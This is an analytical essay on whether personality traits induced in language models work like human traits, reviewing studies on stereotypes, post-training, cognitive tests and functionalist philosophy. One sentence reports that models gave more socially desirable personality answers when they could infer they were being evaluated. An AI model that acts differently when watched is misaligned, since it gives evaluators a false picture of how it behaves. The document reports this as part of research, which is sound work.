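Much of what people write is about personality. In fiction the curious detective solves the case, and advice columnists warn anxious students that their minds may go blank. A model that has learned to continue such text will tend to make a curious character clever, whether or not curious people are clever. Its scores would then reflect a shared belief about personality.

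Text also carries signs of its writers' traits. People who keep asking questions in online forums may, on average, also argue slightly better. Inferring what sort of person is writing helps a model predict the next word, so training could teach it this link even if nobody had stated it. The model's scores would then reflect a real correlation in people.

Even early language models could infer something about an author's personality from text. When Caron and Srivastava used people's own writing to estimate how they would answer a personality questionnaire, the estimates correlated with the writers' actual scores at .44 for BERT and .48 for GPT-2. This result covers only traits. For the parallel to come from people's writing, the text must also show how well the same people reason, and the model must have learned how traits and reasoning are related.

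The BIG5-CHAT experiment comes closest to testing this. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on dialogues styled after real people's Facebook posts. After supervised fine-tuning, the high-openness versions scored slightly higher than the low-openness ones. But short posts show little reasoning, and the test prompts also named the trait, so a shared belief about open people could have produced the same gaps.

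### How much do models know about personality?

The two explanations are hard to separate because popular beliefs about personality are often right. In *Can AI Understand Human Personality?* (2024), Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues asked 254 members of the public and 272 psychologists and behavioural scientists to guess how strongly people's answers to two questionnaire items correlate. One pair was "I am an extraordinary person" and "I am easily discouraged". GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, two leading models of the time, also guessed the correlations for all 249 pairs.

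| Who guessed | Correlation between the median guesses and the true values | Average error of one person or one run |
|---|---|---|
| Public | .88 | .29 |
| Academics | .90 | .20 |
| GPT-4o | .78 | .14 |
| Claude 3 Opus | .80 | .11 |

The public's median guesses followed the true pattern more closely than either model's did. But taking a median over at least 16 people removes a lot of individual error, and without it the public's correlation falls to .68. A single model run still had a smaller average error than a typical person. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that models are better at judging how strong such correlations usually are, while groups of people are better at judging which ones are strongest.

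These models had therefore learned roughly what the public knows. That knowledge could have come from descriptions of people or from people's own writing. All the items came from personality questionnaires, so the study doesn't show whether models have also learned how openness relates to intelligence.

Another study looked for the Big Five inside models without using a questionnaire. Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, gave Llama and Mixtral models personal stories and recorded how probable each of 100 adjectives, such as "energetic" or "bashful", was as a description of the author. This produced a table with a row for each story and a column for each adjective. They then used singular value decomposition, which breaks a table into separate patterns and gives each a strength, σ. The share of the variation that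 the five strongest patterns explain is

share = (σ₁² + … + σ₅²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … )

The share was 74.3%, and each of the five patterns corresponded to one of the Big Five, with extraversion the strongest. GPT-4 had written the stories after being told which Big Five traits each author should have, so we should expect five patterns, and finding them is less impressive than it sounds.

Suh and colleagues also used the adjective probabilities to predict each author's traits. In all four pairs of Llama models, the base version, which had no post-training, was more accurate than the tuned one. For Llama-3-70B, the accuracies were 90.5% and 87.4%. One of the pairs is doubtful because the published figures for the tuned Llama-3.1-70B are identical to Mixtral's for every trait. Models evidently learn the vocabulary of personality in pretraining.

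In a later study, *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave models the Big Five answers of 816 real people and had the models fill in nine other psychological questionnaires as each person would. In their written reasoning, the models first turned the numbers into a short description of the person, then used it to answer. They relied on the same traits as algorithms trained on the data, but couldn't tell which questions within a trait mattered most. The models seem to have applied general ideas about types of people rather than remembered detailed statistics, though a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

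### Signs of a caricature

If models had learned the real links between traits and other things, inducing a trait should have effects of about the right size. Popular belief tends to exaggerate those links. In *What Are Lay Theories of Social Class?*, 105 people guessed how each Big Five trait correlates with social class, a combination of education, income and occupation. The study compared their guesses with measured correlations.

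| Trait | Average guess | Measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | .34 | .16 |
| Conscientiousness | .27 | .08 |
| Extraversion | .15 | −.02 |
| Agreeableness | .03 | −.12 |
| Neuroticism | −.06 | −.08 |

For four of the five traits, people overestimated how strongly the more likeable end is linked to success. A model that had learned a similar association between likeable traits and ability would do better when researchers made it outgoing or organised, even though neither trait goes with higher intelligence in people. This would help explain why models did better when steered towards the likeable end of every trait, as would the possibility that steering towards the other end does more damage.

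Models exaggerate too, at least when they play members of social groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared models' answers with American survey data and found that political views explain about 10% of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles but 60 to 69% of the variation in models' answers. These shares correspond to correlations of about .32 and .80. For confidence in banks, political views explain 1.5% of the variation among people and as much as 67% among models.

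Something similar can happen with traits. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models 826 sets of GPT-4o's answers to a 24-item personality questionnaire and asked them to invent a person to match each set. The invented people showed some known links between personality and background. The team then changed the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, the psychologist Hans Eysenck's term for a cold, impulsive and unconventional tendency. The share of GPT-4o's characters who were non-binary rose from 29% to 89%, and the share with progressive politics rose from 35% to 98%.

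No real population looks like that, so GPT-4o must have relied on an association between unconventional people and particular identities. GPT-3.5 made almost none of its characters non-binary in either condition, which suggests that these associations vary between models. Most experiments on reasoning also push traits to an extreme, which may make caricature especially likely. Fitz and colleagues, for example, put "extremely" before every adjective.

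There is also some evidence that models make poor use of real information about a person's traits. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports a study of 391 people in the UK who gave their views on three topics, read Reddit comments, then gave their views again. Six models tried to predict each person's final view. Adding the person's personality scores and demographic details to the prompt had no consistent effect on accuracy. If a model had learned how traits shape people's thinking, its predictions should have improved, unless traits hardly affect how people respond to such comments, which is quite possible.

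None of these studies measured whether inducing a trait changes how well a model reasons. But together they suggest that when an effect is much larger in models than in people, shared belief explains it better than people's writing does. For example, GPT-5 never cooperated when its agreeableness score was 1.

### What post-training adds

Han and colleagues gave the same Big Five and self-regulation questionnaires to six small base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Each model answered every item 27 times, three times for each combination of three general instructions and three levels of randomness. The team then tested how well the six scores distinguished the tuned models from the base models.

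Tuned models were more open and agreeable and less neurotic than untuned ones. A score one standard deviation higher on openness multiplied the odds that a model was tuned by 4.4 (e^1.48). The same increase multiplied the odds by 2.1 for agreeableness and by 0.3 for neuroticism. Extraversion and conscientiousness did not change significantly. Han and colleagues describe the openness result as a gap of about 1.5 standard deviations between the two groups, but a coefficient of 1.48 in this kind of regression describes a change in odds and doesn't give the size of the gap.

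Tuning also made scores steadier for every trait except agreeableness, and it strengthened the links between the Big Five and self-regulation. The table gives the regression coefficients.

| Trait | Link with self-regulation, base models | Link with self-regulation, tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Not significant | 23.3 |
| Openness | Not significant | 15.2 |
| Conscientiousness | 7.6 | 12.3 |
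| Agreeableness | 6.6 | 11.4 |
| Neuroticism | Not significant | −16.3 |

Han and colleagues conclude that tuning gives models a more coherent and mostly human-like set of traits. The relative strength of the links is not very human-like, though. Self-control is close to the core of conscientiousness, yet its link with extraversion is almost twice as strong as its link with conscientiousness, and human research on extraversion is mixed. All five links have the sign they would have if a tuned model described itself favorably on every question. Amidei and colleagues describe supporting work by Salecha and colleagues, who found that models from several developers gave more desirable Big Five answers once they could infer that someone was evaluating them.

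The links may also have grown because the answers became less noisy. Suppose a trait and self-regulation truly correlate at .50. If both questionnaires have a reliability of .30, the observed correlation is .15. If both have a reliability of .80, it is .40. Tuning could therefore make the links look much stronger without changing the true correlation.

The study is good evidence that post-training makes models describe themselves as more curious, pleasant and calm. But it measured links between self-reports and didn't compare the base and tuned models on reasoning, so it can't show that post-training creates a link between openness and problem solving.

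Post-training could still affect such a link indirectly. Developers train the same model to be friendly and to give correct, carefully explained answers, often with the same examples, so the model may come to link a friendly manner with careful work. Moving it away from the friendly manner might then disrupt the careful work too. If so, the effect of a trait should be weaker in base models and vary between developers who give their assistants different characters. All eight of Chen and colleagues' models were instruction-tuned, so their experiment can't test the first prediction.

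### Similar problems, similar solutions

Chen and colleagues propose that "architecture-independent computational structures" underlie the link between personality and thinking. They draw on Cybernetic Big Five Theory, which treats traits as differences in how a goal-seeking system works. Any such system must divide its effort between looking for new options and using the ones it has, and keep distractions from displacing its goal. A model working through a long problem can try a second method or stay with the first, and can follow its instructions or drift from them. If openness and conscientiousness are settings for these choices, they might affect performance similarly in a brain and a network.

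If true, this would be the most interesting explanation, because we would learn something about thinking in general from the parallel. Chen and colleagues' main evidence for it is that the effects on two benchmarks went in the same direction in models from four developers. But all four models share the same basic design, the transformer, and learned from a lot of similar text, so beliefs common in that text could explain the agreement equally well.

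Inducing the traits through neurons doesn't rule out a stereotype either, because Deng and colleagues' method selects those neurons using text the model wrote in character.

The results also fit poorly with the idea that traits are control settings. If they are, each trait should matter most for tasks that need its kind of control. But every steered version lost accuracy on the same multi-step reasoning benchmark, and extraversion had nearly the largest effect on tests that offer nothing like a reward.

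A system that never learned from human text would provide a better test. An agent that learns to get through mazes by trial and error needs a rule for how often to try a new route instead of the best one so far. Researchers could raise that rate and see whether the agent solves unfamiliar mazes faster and familiar ones more slowly. That result would connect exploration with problem-solving in a way that couldn't come from written descriptions of curious people.

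### A cynic does a maths problem

The four explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

| Source of the parallel | What it predicts | A suitable experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Shared belief | Effects follow popular belief even where it is wrong, and are often too large. | Induce a trait that people wrongly associate with ability. |
| People's own writing | Effects are modest and follow measured data, including links that few people know about. | Induce narrow facets such as altruism. |
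| Post-training | Effects depend on the assistant's default character and are weaker in base models. | Induce the same trait in a base model and its tuned version. |
| Similar control problems | Effects also appear in systems that never learned from human text. | Vary how much a trial-and-error agent explores. |

Openness is a poor choice for separating belief from data because the belief that curious people are clever agrees with the evidence. Cynicism, the view that people act only out of self-interest, is a much better choice. It is close to low trust, which many questionnaires count as part of low agreeableness, though it isn't itself one of the Big Five.

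In *The cynical genius illusion*, Stavrova and Ehlebracht (2019) described a cynical person and an idealistic person to 195 people and asked which of the two should do each task on a list. For tasks that need thinking, such as solving a maths problem, and for abilities such as analytic skill, 70% of the choices went to the cynic. For social tasks, such as cheering up a lovesick teenager, only 6% did. A second study left out the social tasks and described the other person's views as "positive", since "idealistic" may have suggested someone naive. The cynic's share of the thinking tasks and abilities then fell to 56%.

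Using data on about 200,000 people in 30 countries, Stavrova and Ehlebracht found that cynical people actually do worse, generally, on tests of cognitive ability and academic skill. Able people were more likely to be cynical in societies where they had good reason to be, while less able people tended to be cynical everywhere.

A researcher could therefore make a model cynical, then make the same model trusting, and give both versions the same maths problems. If shared belief drives the effect, the cynical version should do better. If the model has learned real links from people's writing, the cynical version should do slightly worse. It should also do worse if post-training has tied good work to a warm manner, so the researcher would need to repeat the test on a base model to tell these two explanations apart. If traits act as control settings, cynicism should make little difference, because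 the problems don't involve other people.

The prompt would have to describe the cynic's view of human nature without words such as "shrewd" or "realistic", which already imply ability. The popular belief also weakened when Stavrova and Ehlebracht changed their study, so it would make sense to first ask the same model which of the two people it expects to do better. If the model picks the cynic and then solves more problems as a cynic, that would be strong evidence for a stereotype, particularly if general damage from steering would have lowered the score.

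No one seems to have published a test of this kind on a language model. The closest is probably Tan and colleagues' test of a Machiavellian persona, since Machiavellianism includes a cynical view of human nature. The persona lowered some scores and raised others, but the tasks were about what other people know and believe, so the experiment doesn't show whether a cynical model gets better or worse at maths.

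## What would count as a functional parallel, and where does the analogy fail?

A trait in a language model is functionally parallel to a human trait if its causes and effects match, even if the mechanisms differ. Chen and colleagues infer such a parallel from effects that mostly went in the expected direction. That is the easiest standard to meet, and the only one that the evidence from reasoning tests comes close to meeting. The analogy with people also fails in places, because steering temporarily changes one system, while human research compares many people with lasting differences.

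### The same state in different machinery

The idea of a functional parallel comes from functionalism, the theory that a mental state's causes and effects make it the kind of state it is, whatever it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives pain as an example. Injury tends to cause pain, and pain tends to cause wincing, anxiety, a belief that something is wrong with the body and a desire for the feeling to stop. On this view, any creature in a state with these causes and effects is in pain, even if it is made of silicon.

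A mental state's role includes its links to other mental states. This distinguishes functionalism from behaviourism, the older view that a mental state is only a tendency to behave in certain ways. A person who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry, and a skilled actor can wince convincingly without being in pain.

Hilary Putnam made an early argument for functionalism in *The Nature of Mental States* (1967). He argued against the theory that pain is a particular physical and chemical state of the brain. On that theory, mammals, reptiles and octopuses would have to be in the same physical state whenever they were in pain. Putnam conceded that this was possible, since octopuses and mammals separately evolved very similar eyes. But the theory was meant to cover every mental state, so it would be refuted if even one, such as hunger, had a different chemistry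 in the two animals. Philosophers use the term multiple realisation for the possibility that different machinery can produce the same mental state.

Putnam described an organism by a table of probabilities, one for each combination of state and input:

P(next state, output | current state, input)

A language model fits this description rather well, with its weights as the table and its activations and the text so far as the current state. But Putnam noted that everything fits some table of this kind, so the fit alone is little evidence of a functional parallel. The parallel depends on whether the particular states in the table play the same roles.

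In 1972 the philosopher David Lewis showed how to define a state by its role without naming it. Openness, for example, might be defined as an internal state that unfamiliar things bring about and that makes the system look for more information, which in turn raises its scores on reasoning tests. A person or a model has openness in this sense if it has a state that fits this description.

Experiments on models mostly test what a trait changes and reveal little about what causes it, because the researcher supplies the cause. Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing causes. Their neuroticism feature was active in 322 of 500 sentences about neurotic behaviour and 48 of 500 about calm behaviour. When another model reworded the sentences, the counts were 252 and 101. The feature therefore tracks meaning to some extent, but nearly half of the difference depended on the wording. The sentences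 also described someone else's worry, and reading about that is quite different from facing a threat.

### How closely must the roles match?

Two roles can look the same in outline but differ in detail. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, Bechtel and Mundale (1997) use the example of hunger, which is the same in people and octopuses if it means whatever makes an animal seek food, but different if the comparison includes which foods the animal wants and how it finds them. Bechtel and Mundale argue that philosophers made multiple realisation look common by comparing minds in less detail than brains.

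In an experiment described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers redirected ferrets' optic nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the ferrets could apparently still see. The result is weaker evidence than it first seemed that different brain tissue can do the same job, because the ferrets saw much worse than normal ones and the tissue receiving their signals had developed some of the features of ordinary visual tissue.

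A claim that a model's openness works like a person's is similarly incomplete without a standard of comparison. The table lists five standards, from least to most demanding.

| Standard | What it requires | Evidence on traits in models |
|---|---|---|
| Same sign | Raising the trait moves scores in the direction that human research predicts. | Mostly met for openness and less reliably for neuroticism. Human data give no firm direction for the other three traits. |
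| Comparable size | The effect is about as large as in people. | Unknown for reasoning tests. In games, effects are larger than in people, sometimes by a lot. |
| Same selectivity | The trait affects the tasks that it affects in people and leaves others alone. | Mostly not met. |
| Same errors | The wrong answers are of the kind that people with the trait give. | Almost untested. |
| Same process | The same steps lead from the trait to the score. | Not shown for any trait. |

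The size of a trait's effect is hard to judge because researchers measure it differently in people and models. A human correlation of .17 means that people one standard deviation higher in openness score .17 standard deviations higher in ability, on average. Someone very open would therefore score about .68 standard deviations, or ten IQ points, higher on average than someone very closed, four standard deviations away in openness. A researcher would have to choose a population of models to make the same calculation for a model. An 11-point gap on MMLU-Pro is about 0.7 standard deviations among Chen and colleagues' eight unsteered models but just over 1 among the four mid-sized ones.

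Guessing correctly predicts whether a trait raises or lowers one score half the time, but six benchmarks can be ranked from most to least affected in 720 ways, so correctly predicting the whole ranking would be impressive. In Chen and colleagues' results, however, making a model curious, careless or calm had the same broad effect, raising scores for following instructions and lowering them on multi-step reasoning. Zhang and colleagues did find a different pattern of gains and losses for each trait, but they report no statistical test of whether these patterns match those in people, and creative skill changed far more with neuroticism than with openness.

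A functionalist might object that requiring the same errors is too strict. Zhang and colleagues cite the psychologist Gordon Allport's view that different actions can express one trait, so comforting a friend and accepting a compromise may both express agreeableness. This is a fair objection to requiring identical answers, but errors are still some of the best evidence about how a system reached its answer, and they can differ greatly between people and models even when a trait's effects go in the same direction in both.

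### Shared directions and different mistakes

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how wide this gap can be. The researchers gave written versions of 13 psychological tests to 54 open models, with 0.36 billion to 141 billion weights, and compared the results with published human data. They didn't induce any traits in the models.

In the Stroop test, people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. This is harder when the word names a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink. For the models, a written colour label replaced the ink. Conflict between word and colour lowered accuracy for both people and models, but by very different amounts.

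| | Word and colour agree | Word and colour conflict | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.6% | 92.5% | 5.1 points |
| Models | 92.6% | 55.5% | 37.1 points |

The models' drop was about seven times as large as people's, though a study that recorded only the direction would count this as a match. The models answered with the word itself on 37.6% of the conflicting items, compared with 4.2% for people. Those answers made up about 84% of the models' errors on these items and 56% of people's.

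In the 2-back test, a subtler example, letters appear one at a time, and the task is to say whether each matches the letter two places earlier. Some letters are lures, which appeared recently but not two places earlier. Both people and models were more likely to report a match for a lure than for an ordinary wrong letter, but the models were barely doing the task. They reported a match for 33% of the ordinary wrong letters, compared with 7% for people. They also said "match" only 5 percentage points more often for true matches than for lures, compared with 37 points for people.

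Hou and colleagues also measured how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Their score is the chance that a random correct answer received more confidence than a random wrong one, so .5 is no better than guessing. People scored .71 and the models .57. The models' token probabilities scored .76 in the 41 models where they were easiest to read. These probabilities evidently contained information about the models' accuracy that was missing from their stated confidence, so a researcher who asked a "confident" persona how sure it was would get a poor measure of its confidence.

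Some of these differences are smaller in larger models. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion weights, the extra Stroop interference was about 4 points, and the uncertainty range included zero. Their excess of false matches in the 2-back test was still 35 points. In another test, none of the nine responded when it should have held back, while people did so 21% of the time.

Some effects also went in opposite directions in people and models. When people hear a list of 16 words five times, they recall about 1.5 more words each time. The models recalled 13.5 words on the first round, compared with 7.2 for people, then got slightly worse. The list was still in the models' input, so this wasn't really a test of memory.

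Some of the differences between people and models may come from changes to the tests, since no person took the written versions, which also removed time pressure. Hou and colleagues tested no closed models, and all but three of their models answered directly instead of reasoning first. The results are good evidence that people and models can behave differently even when an effect has the same direction in both, but they don't show how the strongest current systems would perform.

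The same method would help with traits. If steering a model towards neuroticism weakens its control of attention, as Attentional Control Theory would suggest, the model should more often answer the Stroop test with the written word instead of its colour. If steering only damages the model, it should also name colours that appear nowhere in the question more often.

Another result complicates predictions about selectivity. Hou and colleagues sorted the tests into five groups by what psychologists designed them to measure, such as working memory. These groups did not reliably help predict models' scores, and about 15% of random groupings did at least as well. Two working-memory tests correlated at .32 in people and .08 in models. If such tests don't correlate in models, models may have no single working-memory ability for neuroticism to impair. This evidence is tentative, because the overall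 difference between people and models in how the tests group together could be due to chance.

### Comparing people and changing one system

A comparison across people and a change within one system can give opposite results.

Suppose being better organised helps everyone on a test, but less able people have learned to rely more on being organised. The example below uses a ten-point scale for how organised each person is.

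| Person | Usual organisation | Usual score | Organisation raised by 2 | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 2 | 80 | 4 | 84 |
| Ben | 5 | 70 | 7 | 74 |
| Carol | 8 | 60 | 10 | 64 |

A survey of their usual scores would find that organised people do worse, by 3.3 points for each point of organisation. But each of them would gain 2 points for every extra point. Both figures are correct, and they are related as follows:

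slope across people = effect within a person + slope linking ability to the trait

−3.3 = 2 − 5.3

The last figure describes how much less able the more organised people were to begin with. Steering a model introduces no such difference, because the model starts with the same ability in every condition.

Real data show similar reversals. According to *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, people who respond faster on tests are often more accurate, but a person who tries to go faster makes more mistakes. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes work by Fisher and colleagues on six sets of data. Across people, more fear always went with more avoidance, but within individuals the link varied, and a few people seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid. In *Simpson's paradox in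 psychological science*, Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) argue that such reversals are more common than psychologists assume, and that the risk is greatest when someone draws conclusions about individuals from a whole population.

Functionalists can reasonably reply that a role consists of causes and effects, and that steering measures an effect directly, so the comparison across people is the weaker evidence. But that would make the large meta-analyses, which compare different people, the wrong source of predictions. Even though conscientiousness has almost no correlation with ability across people, each person might still do better when made more careful. If so, the higher scores of conscientious models could be more human-like than they look. To find out, researchers would need to test the same people when they are more and less careful, or more and less curious.

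### Baselines and borrowed traits

A steered model can also be compared with an exact baseline, the same model without steering. People have no such baseline, because everyone has some level of extraversion, and an average level is only the middle of the scale.

This difference is smaller than it seems, because an unsteered model already has a personality profile from its post-training. Its baseline is therefore closer to a person's usual self than to a mind without traits. The bigger problem is that steering can cause general damage to the model. Ordinary changes of mood don't do this to people, and the main neuron-steering studies didn't control for it.

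A steered trait also ends as soon as the software stops applying it, while a person's traits last for years. A functionalist can answer that a state's role doesn't depend on how long it lasts, since a pain that lasts a second is still a pain. Researchers also partly choose how long a steered trait lasts. Adding the same vector at every token has the same effect as adding a constant to a layer's output, which a developer could store in the model permanently.

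Still, a steered tendency is closer to a temporary state, such as nerves before an exam, than to a lasting trait. Researchers should therefore compare its effects with results from experiments that briefly make people anxious or curious. For neuroticism, that would mean relying less on correlations with questionnaire scores and more on studies of anxiety during a task.

Multiple realisation suggests a further test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* distinguishes two forms of it, which it traces to Jerry Fodor. Different kinds of creature might have the same mental state, or a single system might produce that state in different physical ways at different times. Prompting, fine-tuning and steering change a model in different ways, but if all three produce the same functional state, they should have similar effects on its scores. Yet whether extraversion raises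 or lowers scores depends on the method used to induce it. So the three methods cannot all be producing the same state of extraversion, even if the resulting models give the same answers to a questionnaire.

### Who or what has the trait?

Asha's curiosity clearly belongs to her, but a language model's curiosity could belong to any of several things. Which one is most plausible depends on how the curiosity was induced.

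- The weights are the most lasting part of a model, so they are the natural bearer of its default personality and of anything that fine-tuning adds. Steering leaves them unchanged, and the same weights can run a curious conversation and an incurious one at the same time.
- A single conversation has its own text and activations. It can carry a steered or prompted trait, but it may last only a few minutes.
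- A character in the conversation can have traits that the rest of the system lacks, as a character in a novel does.

Another candidate is the internal feature that Zhang and colleagues call the "person". This gives researchers something specific to adjust. But Putnam treated pain as a state of a whole organism, and a single feature seems to fill at most part of a trait's role.

Putnam also required that a creature that feels pain not divide into parts that each have the organisation needed for pain. He wanted to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single creature that feels pain. If the same rule applied to traits, and each conversation had the organisation needed for a trait, then the weights that run thousands of conversations would not also have the trait. Extending the rule from pain to traits is speculative.

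Some prompted traits look most like an actor's performance. GPT-4.1, when prompted to be careless, did worse than guessing on moral questions. The carelessness seems to belong to a character the model was playing, while the model itself was still competent.

Functionalists would decide between the candidates by asking which has the right causes and effects. A researcher could steer a model towards openness, tell it to play an incurious clerk and give it a hard problem. If the model still tried several ways of solving it, the openness would extend beyond the character. If it behaved exactly like the clerk, the character would be the better candidate. Frising and Balcells found something like the second result. Their steering had no visible effect when the prompt described an extravert, although they steered only at the last token of the input. This approach makes the question testable, but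 the answer may vary by trait and method.

### Would a parallel mean that a model feels anything?

A link between a trait and test scores would be very little evidence about whether a model experiences anything. Neuroticism is the trait that makes people wonder, because real anxiety is unpleasant. If steering a model towards neuroticism made it give the same wrong answers as anxious people, and for similar reasons, it would share the part of anxiety's role that concerns attention and performance, but we still wouldn't know whether it shared the rest.

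Putnam's own account of pain also requires that the organism have something like an order of preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage to its body. The organism must strongly prefer to avoid those signals. The experiments on traits don't test for any of this. Lin makes a similar point about anxiety, which in people presupposes a sense of time, a self that persists and a body that threats can harm. He writes that researchers have not established these features in current language models. Functionalists could disagree about whether all of them are part of anxiety's functional role. A text-only model can't be anxious if a body is essential, but it might be if anxiety is defined by how threat affects attention and choice.

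Others doubt that filling the role would be enough. Functionalists criticise behaviourism for attributing mental states too widely, since it would count a good actor as being in pain, and brain-state theories for attributing them too narrowly, since they might exclude the octopus. Block argues in *Troubles with Functionalism* that functionalism has the same problems. If he is right, it might still be uncertain whether a model feels anything even if the roles matched completely.

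If moral status requires the capacity to suffer, a trait's effect on a model's maths scores is no evidence of that capacity, and neither is the model's statement that it feels anxious. The lack of a functional parallel would be equally weak evidence that a model has no experiences. Putnam assumed that octopuses feel pain, and finding that an octopus's curiosity has no effect on how well it solves puzzles would be no reason to doubt him.
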